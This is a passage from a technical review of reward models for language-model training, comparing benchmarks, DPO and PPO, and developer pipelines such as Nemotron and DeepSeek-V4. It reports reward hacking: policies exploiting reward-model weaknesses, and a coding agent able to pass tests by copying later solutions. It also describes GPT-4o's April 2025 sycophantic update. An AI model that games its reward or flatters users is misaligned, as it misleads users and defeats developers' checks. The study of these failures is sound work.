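To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with leave-one-out REINFORCE. They fitted five reward models to gold labels, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy rather than an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

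| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted, 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted, no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed gold reward improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell.

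After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six reward models, and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Without that model, the correlation with accuracy would be higher. Among the other five, which were fitted, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two mattered.

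High variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed between policies.

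### Mistakes that speed up training

In the example, the flawed model did better than the exact one, which scores every response correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. How fast a response gains probability depends on both its score and how common it already is. The mediocre response B starts out three times as common as C, so under the exact model its share grows from 30% to 54% before C replaces it. The flawed model scores B too low, so the policy moves directly to C.

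Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They also identify errors that do almost no harm, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never gives. This second result covers only a limited training time and scores between −1 and 1. It therefore does not contradict the case of response D, which has a mistaken score of 10 and dominates the optimal policy, the end point of training.

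Developers cannot deliberately build helpful errors into a reward model unless they already know which responses are mediocre. The theory is more useful for evaluating reward models without penalising harmless errors. Shang and colleagues propose a modified accuracy that also counts a test as passed if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. In the example, the flawed model's average score over the starting policy's responses is 0.32, and it gives A only 0.2, so it would pass the modified test despite wrongly ranking A above B.

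They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small policies, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers call evaluating reward models an open problem.

The same reasoning applies when a program computes the reward. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy constraints such as starting the response with a verb, two at a time. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. In other cases, giving half the reward for each worked and the stricter reward failed, so neither method works in every case.

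### Benchmarks designed to predict training results

Other researchers have looked for tests that better predict training results. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on the customs, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. They trained a policy with GRPO against each of 17 reward models and measured its performance on multilingual cultural tasks. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' performance (r² above 0.6), compared with less than 10% for scores on a translated version of the original RewardBench.

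The rival benchmark tests general skills, so the result mainly shows that a test predicts performance better when it covers the same subject. GPT-4o also helped write and translate the benchmark's questions and later rated the policies' open-ended answers, which could inflate the correlation. The strong correlation is still notable because Zhang and colleagues used the same starting policy, β and number of reward models as Malik and colleagues. GRPO divides by the spread, which may have removed some of the differences that mattered under PPO, but neither study tested this.

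*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. RRM-32B was trained specially for judging, while Qwen3-14B is a general language model. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B chose the preferred response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, and they were as close on two other benchmarks. Yet a policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained against RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising.

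The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for a bad reason. In their illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its reasons failed the check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A stricter score, which requires both the right choice and matching reasons, therefore separates the two clearly:

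RRM-32B: 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) ≈ 31%

Qwen3-14B: 0.741 × (1 − 0.400) ≈ 44%

Across the study's seven reward models, the policies' average performance had a correlation of 0.366 with ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the stricter score. Almost all of this difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of about 0.81 and 0.90. RRM-32B's failure is a good reason to examine a reward model's reasoning, but one case is weak evidence that the stricter score is generally a much better predictor.

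Lai and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They trained pairs of generative reward models from the same starting point, rewarding one for correct choices alone and the other only when its reasons also passed the check. The two 14-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 75.5% and 76.3%, but the policies trained against them averaged 59.4 and 61.7 across eight evaluations. The 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar gap. Training on choices alone raised the failure rate of the reasons from 40% to 47%. However, the model trained on reasons had extra help from a much larger language model, which checked its explanations. The check could also reward explanations that are plausible but not the real basis of the choice.

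*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each question has two responses of good general quality, but only one meets the user's stated needs. No reward model chose correctly more than about 76% of the time. The researchers then ranked six reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark and by the performance of policies trained against them with PPO. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With best-of-16 sampling instead of PPO, it was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both earlier benchmarks.

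Ma and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Swapping two reward models in the ranking could account for the whole difference between 0.14 and 0.37. The narrow margins of error they report for each reward model's accuracy reflect the number of questions and don't account for the small number of reward models.

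In each of these three studies, the researchers who reported a benchmark's advantage had also built the benchmark. They chose the competing benchmarks, policies and tasks for the comparison, and such choices can unintentionally favour a new benchmark. For a stronger test, another group could train policies after the benchmarks were fixed, against reward models that none of the benchmarks' makers had selected.

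### Who judges the trained policies

Most of these experiments also did not use human judges to evaluate the trained policies. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues measured success mainly with ArmoRM, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for open-ended answers, and Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model. These evaluations would miss any bias that the judging model shares with the reward model. Ma and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But they had constructed each pair so that the two responses differed sharply in whether they met the user's needs, and responses from two trained policies may be much harder to tell apart.

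Frick and colleagues trained language models with selected reward models and had people vote on the results on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that voters liked less. The researchers therefore built their own benchmark from 16,038 earlier votes and the questions with 32 responses each, and used the trial to find which measurements best predicted the voters' choices. Lai and colleagues point out that Frick and colleagues trained the policies with DPO on a fixed set of responses. The reward models therefore never scored text from a policy that was changing in response to their scores, which is where PPO most often exposes their errors.

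## Comparisons with training on the preferences directly

Fitting a reward model adds no human judgements to the preference triples, and errors in the model can ruin a policy optimised against it. DPO trains the policy directly on the triples, without a separate reward model, so comparing the two approaches helps to show what that model contributes.

### Solving for the reward

The optimal policy for a reward r is π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

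r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

For responses A, B and C at β = 1, the optimal policy changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z (0.77).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the score differences that the Bradley-Terry loss uses. Substituting the formula into that loss gives the DPO loss:

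L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is still a maximum-likelihood fit to the judges' choices, as Han and colleagues note, but β·log(π_θ/π_ref), called the policy's implicit reward, replaces the score. The gradient on one triple is the same as for a reward model, with β·∇log π_θ in place of ∇r, so each step makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Computing the gradient takes only the probabilities of two recorded responses under two models, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones.

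### When both routes reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the one-stage and two-stage routes have the same optimum under certain conditions. Both routes must use the same triples, reference policy and β. The reward model must be able to express the same set of reward functions as the policy can express through its implicit rewards. Training must find the true optimum at every stage, and the policy network must be able to represent it. The result holds for any number of triples, however well or poorly they cover the possible responses.

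Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved an apparently contrary result. Every policy that the two-stage route can produce minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't come from the two-stage route. In their example, the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third, and the only label prefers the first response to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of the second response is zero, whatever the probability of the third. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss. The KL penalty rules this policy out, because the divergence is infinite when a policy gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

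The example depends on a probability of exactly zero, which a language model does not normally assign. If the reference policy gave the third response once in 1,000 times, the same policy would be optimal at β = 1 for a reward model that scored the third response about 8.4 above the first. The single label is no evidence against that score. The bad solution would then be optimal under both routes, as would many good ones, and the labels would not determine which one training finds.

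In practice, training does not reach the optimum, even after the extensive searches over settings that Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran for PPO, GRPO and DPO. The result therefore depends on the path training takes, and adjusting a scalar head moves a network along a different path from adjusting token probabilities. The function classes may also differ. If the policy network cannot express the true reward, DPO produces an approximation that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes this problem.

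### PPO against DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported that the method matched or outperformed PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. Xu and colleagues disputed this a year later. They used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's response in 42% of comparisons and the DPO policy's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

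They also trained the model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and measured the results with the dataset's own evaluation models.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
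| DPO in four rounds on the policy's own responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO did badly when the responses in the dataset differed from those the policy would write. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset before DPO reduced the mismatch, and so did training on the policy's own responses. But a learned reward model labelled the policy's responses, so the fifth row does not show that DPO works without one.

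The largest differences between PPO and DPO were on programming contest problems, where PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4% and DPO reduced it to zero. PPO's reward in that experiment came from running test cases, so the result compares two training algorithms and is not evidence about learned rewards. PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, a plain version with small batches cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised the rate to 44.4%.

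In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on identical data from each of five preference datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The supervised model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
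| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO overall in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Switching datasets changed DPO's score by up to 6.3 points. PPO did better at coding with all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, but its answers were less truthful with four of them. PPO also led in safety by an average of 2.3 points, but only because DPO reduced the model's safety much more than PPO did on the Chatbot Arena dataset. Without that dataset, PPO was 0.2 points behind.

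A separate reward model can also be larger than the policy. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the policy's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their results don't support this, because PPO's lead over DPO was as large on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, as on any other.

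Newer results are mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives scores averaged over eight kinds of task. PPO led DPO by 4.94 to 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, where DPO left the model slightly worse than before training. PPO trailed DPO by 6.23 to 6.45 on Llama-3.2-3B, and a third model scored 7.37 with PPO and 7.39 with DPO. These gaps are small and go in both directions, so they do not favour either method.

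### The same loss on both routes

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their optimiser and the responses they train on, so any of these could cause a difference in their results. Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the DPO loss both for training with a reward model and for training directly on the preferences. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

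The one-stage route was DPO on the human-labelled pairs. The two-stage route first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same supervised model and adding only a scalar head. It then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Both routes used the same DPO settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of the two-stage method also improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

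One explanation is that responses from the current policy are more useful for training than old ones. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these responses come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs, so they contain no new information about what people prefer, and an ideal learner would gain nothing from them.

But gradient training is not an ideal learner. The DPO loss depends only on the recorded responses, so nothing in it directly stops an unrecorded response, such as D in the earlier examples, from becoming more common. If the policy generates its own training responses, D soon appears among them and the reward model can give it a low score, though this helps only if the reward model is right about D.

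Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples were not helping simply by making the optimisation easier. The two-stage round still improved the DPO policy when every summary in the dataset came from the supervised model, so the improvement does not seem to depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data.

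The reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the policies' implicit rewards did, and they selected better summaries in best-of-n sampling. Both learned from the same pairs, so the gap is not explained by a difference in training data.

### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that a good judge is often simpler to learn than a good writer. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose every token before it knows how the response will end. Leaving out the reference policy and setting β to 1, the optimal policy gives the token a, after the text s, a weight of

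Σ exp( r(x,y) )

where the sum runs over every response that begins with s followed by a. Each choice of token therefore depends on the scores of all its possible continuations. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A few comparisons can teach a reward model that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs to know which way to turn in every cell.

On this account, fitting a reward model narrows the search for a policy. The reward model learns a fairly simple scoring rule that explains the labels, and training then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but don't correspond to any simple rule. The theorem about matching function classes still holds, but the same function can be harder for one network to learn than for the other.

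If this explanation is right, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing easier, and the two-stage round improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about one point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary not given to the model. To predict this score, a network would have to work out the reference summary, which it could then write. The two-stage round gave no improvement in this test.

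The results of both tests match the prediction, but each test changes more than how hard the outputs are to judge. For example, two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind. The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough data, but the gap did not shrink as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the available datasets are still far too small, which may be true but makes the theory harder to refute.

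### Reliance on particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different reason for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. As an implicit reward model, the model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a model with a scalar head, even though it could not generate a single correct route.

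Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly even if its policy rarely generates a correct one. To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, the policy need only multiply the probability of correct answers by exp(δ/β). At β = 1, a margin of 4.6 multiplies that probability by about 100. A policy that solved a problem once in a billion attempts would then solve it once in ten million, and still rank every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating correct answers may explain why DPO produces worse policies, but not that it explains why DPO's implicit rewards are less accurate.

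They trace the lower accuracy to how each model generalises. Suppose that all answers are one token long and that only the output layer is trained. With a scalar head, learning that "yes" beats "no" also raises the score of any answer with a hidden state like that of "yes". The implicit model has separate output weights for each token, and the loss on this pair depends only on the weights for "yes" and "no". Training leaves the weights for "sure" and "nope" unchanged, so the model cannot learn from this pair which of those two is better.

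The effect can be worse when responses are longer and all parameters are trained. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one wording had lowered the probability of others with the same meaning.

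In more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
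| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but clearly better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The accuracies are only indirect evidence about the trained policies, because more accurate reward models often fail to produce better policies.

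This account would also explain the ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L gives higher scores for particular words, so a model that relies on particular words should not be at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A policy trained with DPO has no separate proxy reward to exploit, but its quality can still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, the policies were best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

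Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, declined less than the smallest. Penalising length did not prevent the decline.

The choice of loss mattered more. If z is the difference in implicit reward between the winner and the loser, DPO's loss is −log σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z) and IPO uses (z − 1)². Beyond z = 1, SLiC's loss is flat and IPO's rises. SLiC behaved much like DPO, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and declined less.

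Rafailov and colleagues blame the fact that many policies can fit the same preference labels equally well. Suppose one judge prefers the first of two responses, another prefers the second, and the reference policy gives both equally often. Any policy that gives the two responses equal probability then minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives each 1% of the time and a third response, absent from the training data, 98% of the time. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability from the two responses in the pair to unseen ones.

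Falling probabilities for preferred responses are not always a bad sign, however. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those responses first, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is roughly −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the summarisation runs, quality at first improved as this average fell.

A developer also gets little warning of the decline, because among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed a clear relationship with the win rate. Someone has to judge newly generated responses to find out when to stop training.

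### Cost and the methods in between

DPO's main advantages are practical. Ivison and colleagues note that it doesn't need to generate text during training, a step that is usually slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that DPO uses two models to PPO's four and is more stable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as with DPO. PPO also takes skill to run, as Xu and colleagues' trouble with small batches shows. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a team that chose DPO would have given up 0.7 points but could have gained far more by spending the savings on better preference data.

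A developer can also combine parts of both approaches. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests online DPO to avoid DPO's dependence on a fixed dataset. Xu and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues used versions in which a reward model ranks the policy's latest responses and the DPO loss replaces PPO. Developers can therefore decide whether to fit a separate reward model independently of whether to train on the policy's own responses.

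| | Responses from a fixed dataset | Responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | Ordinary DPO | DPO on responses ranked by the implicit reward |
| Separate reward model | DPO on pairs that the reward model labelled | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Nash learning, the game between policies, falls outside the table because it uses fresh responses but no scores.

Swamy and colleagues' best-of-n tests are relevant to the top right of the table. They sampled summaries from a DPO policy and used an implicit reward, learned from the same preference pairs, to choose the best. This raised the win rate, so ranking the responses of a policy trained without a reward model can still improve its results. A separate reward model fitted to the same labels ranked those summaries considerably better.

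## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the comparisons so far isolate one reward or one training method, but developers of deployed models combine several. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as "a standard stage of post-training", the training that follows pretraining. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists it as one of three main methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Lambert also cites an estimate that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The estimate covers every kind of reward, so it does not show how much of that computing goes into learned preferences.

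### Preference rewards in current models

Developers arrange these parts in different ways. The table compares two NVIDIA models, from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Model | Source of the preference judgements | How the policy learns from them | Use of checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model trained on human comparisons and synthetic safety data | GRPO | Separate stages before and after |
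| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Generative reward model that scores each rubric separately | Reinforcement learning of a specialist, then distillation | Same stage at first, then other specialists |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself, guided by rubrics | GRPO on specialists, then distillation | Tasks that rules or tests can check |
| Olmo 3 | Another language model, or the assumption that a larger model writes better responses | DPO | A later stage |

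For Nemotron 3 Nano, a policy with 30 billion parameters, NVIDIA built the reward model from a Qwen model with 235 billion. The human comparisons came from HelpSteer3 and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Given a conversation and two responses, the reward model writes out their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

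NVIDIA did not use the Bradley-Terry loss. It trained the reward model with GRPO, using the reward

R = −10·F − |h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |s − S|

where h₁, h₂ and s are the model's three scores, H₁, H₂ and S are the labels, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the model gives 3, 3 and 3, the reward is −3. A program can compute this reward, so learning to predict preferences becomes a checkable task.

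During training, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged these in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. When a pair's helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking score breaks the tie.

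With this method, a response's reward may depend on which two other responses it is compared with. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compared every response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averaged the scores for separate rubrics instead of asking for one overall score.

Nemotron 3 Nano's outputs quickly grew longer during preference training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the final answer, and the reward model does not receive that reasoning as input. NVIDIA therefore adjusted the rewards within each group of 16 responses, giving the response with the shortest reasoning half a point more than the one with the longest, and did the same for answer length. A response could earn another half point for having the shortest reasoning, and another for having the shortest answer, but only if its quality score was in about the top fifth of the group. *Nemotron 3 Nano*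 reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would not detect other side effects, such as the rise in stated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length.

### From specialists to one model

Nemotron 3.5 Super and DeepSeek-V4 both went through a stage of on-policy distillation, which Lambert says the latest GPT models also use. Developers first train several specialists, called teachers, and then train a single student model to imitate them on responses that the student itself writes. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, each token in a response gets the advantage

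log π_T − log π_S

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token. One teacher learned mainly from preference rewards. It scored the responses to 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

This step doesn't use a reward model, but reward model scores still affect the result. The teachers and the student started from the same checkpoint, which can serve as π_ref. At the start of distillation, the advantages over a whole response therefore sum to log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the teacher's implicit reward, as defined in DPO, divided by β. Reward model errors that changed the teacher's probabilities would also affect the student.

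The published scores do not show how much the preference reward contributed. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, compared with 34.3 for the earlier and much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Super scored 70.9 and Ultra scored 82.9. Between the two models, NVIDIA changed the preference data, the comparison method, the supervised data and the set of teachers. It also used the internal benchmark to evaluate the preference-trained teacher, so the chat score is not independent evidence of what users prefer.

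### Stronger policies and stronger reward models

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger of two policies did not exploit the proxy reward model any sooner. They held the proxy fixed and measured both the proxy and gold rewards, while NVIDIA describes a pattern across models that also differed in other ways. The results do not contradict each other, because NVIDIA's models were far more capable.

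NVIDIA responded by building a new reward model from Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. It also ran several rounds of preference training. After each round, it tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected data aimed at the weaknesses it found. The reward model can score responses by written principles, so developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. NVIDIA had already used such principles in *Nemotron 3 Super* to guide the model's behaviour on safety and how it describes itself.

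DeepSeek went further and used the policy as its own reward model, so the reward model always has as many parameters as the policy. It replaced the scalar reward model with rubrics and trained the same network both to write responses and to judge them, using only a small set of human annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, a network that misses a mistake when writing may also miss it when judging, and in the ensemble experiments, checks by models that shared a fault did not remove it.

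*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that Shopee, an online retailer, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a fixed preference dataset and froze it before training a policy at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. Where a reference answer exists, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the reward model scores its response at least as high as the reference, and 0 otherwise. This limits how much a mistaken score can add to the reward. But once all the policy's responses score at least as high as the reference, they all get 1, and the reward no longer shows which is best.

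Policies can also exploit checkable rewards. A coding agent could pass the tests by copying the correct solution from the project's later history. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked the agent from downloading it again. NVIDIA also included preference rewards when training a teacher model to follow instructions and be factually accurate, to keep the policy from overfitting to the other tasks.

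### Learning from users' clicks and ratings

Developers of popular products can also collect signals from users at very little cost. Some are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and others are implicit, such as copying a response or continuing a conversation. Neither kind is a preference triple, because the user reacts to a single response without comparing it with another.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why a missing click is hard to interpret. A copied response reflects both satisfaction and a decision to act:

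P(copy) = P(satisfied) · P(copy, if satisfied)

Suppose a factual answer and a friendly reply each satisfy 60% of users. If satisfied users copy the factual answer half the time but the friendly reply only 5% of the time, the copying rates are 30% and 3%. A model trained with every uncopied response labelled bad would greatly underrate the friendly reply.

If users' tendency to give feedback depends only on the prompt, this error does little harm, because responses to the same prompt are still ranked correctly. But it can also depend on the response. Suppose a clarifying question satisfies 80% of users and 2% of those press thumbs-up, while an immediate answer satisfies 60% and 10% of those press it. The question gets a thumbs-up 1.6% of the time and the answer 6% of the time, so the less satisfying response appears much better.

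*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, found that users often left an early clarifying question unrated but rated the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The model relied partly on the user's mood in earlier turns and the type of task, which are weak evidence of the latest response's quality.

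In a small study, these predictors had ranked chat models largely as the preference reward model did. But they proved unsuitable as direct rewards, so the developers now use them only as additional scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling. This fits the earlier finding that a score can be good for comparing finished models, or for choosing among a few samples, and still be a poor target for reinforcement learning.

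Wang and colleagues propose separately estimating how likely a response is to satisfy the user and how likely a satisfied user is to click. They prove that their loss is unbiased if the model correctly estimates how likely each unclicked response is to have satisfied the user. Clicks alone cannot guarantee a correct estimate, because the click rate is only the product of the two probabilities. Satisfaction of 80% with action 10% of the time gives the same click rate as satisfaction of 40% with action 20% of the time. In experiments with clicks simulated from existing ratings, the method produced more accurate reward models and better policies, but these experiments did not test how well it separates the two probabilities for real users.

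### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

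OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

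A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering response 0.5 lower than a candid one, while the reward from user feedback scores it 1.5 higher. If user feedback has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering response leads by

−0.5·(1 − w) + 1.5·w = 2w − 0.5

The table gives the optimal policy at β = 0.1 if the reference policy flatters 30% of the time.

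| Weight on user feedback | Lead of the flattering response | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 54% |
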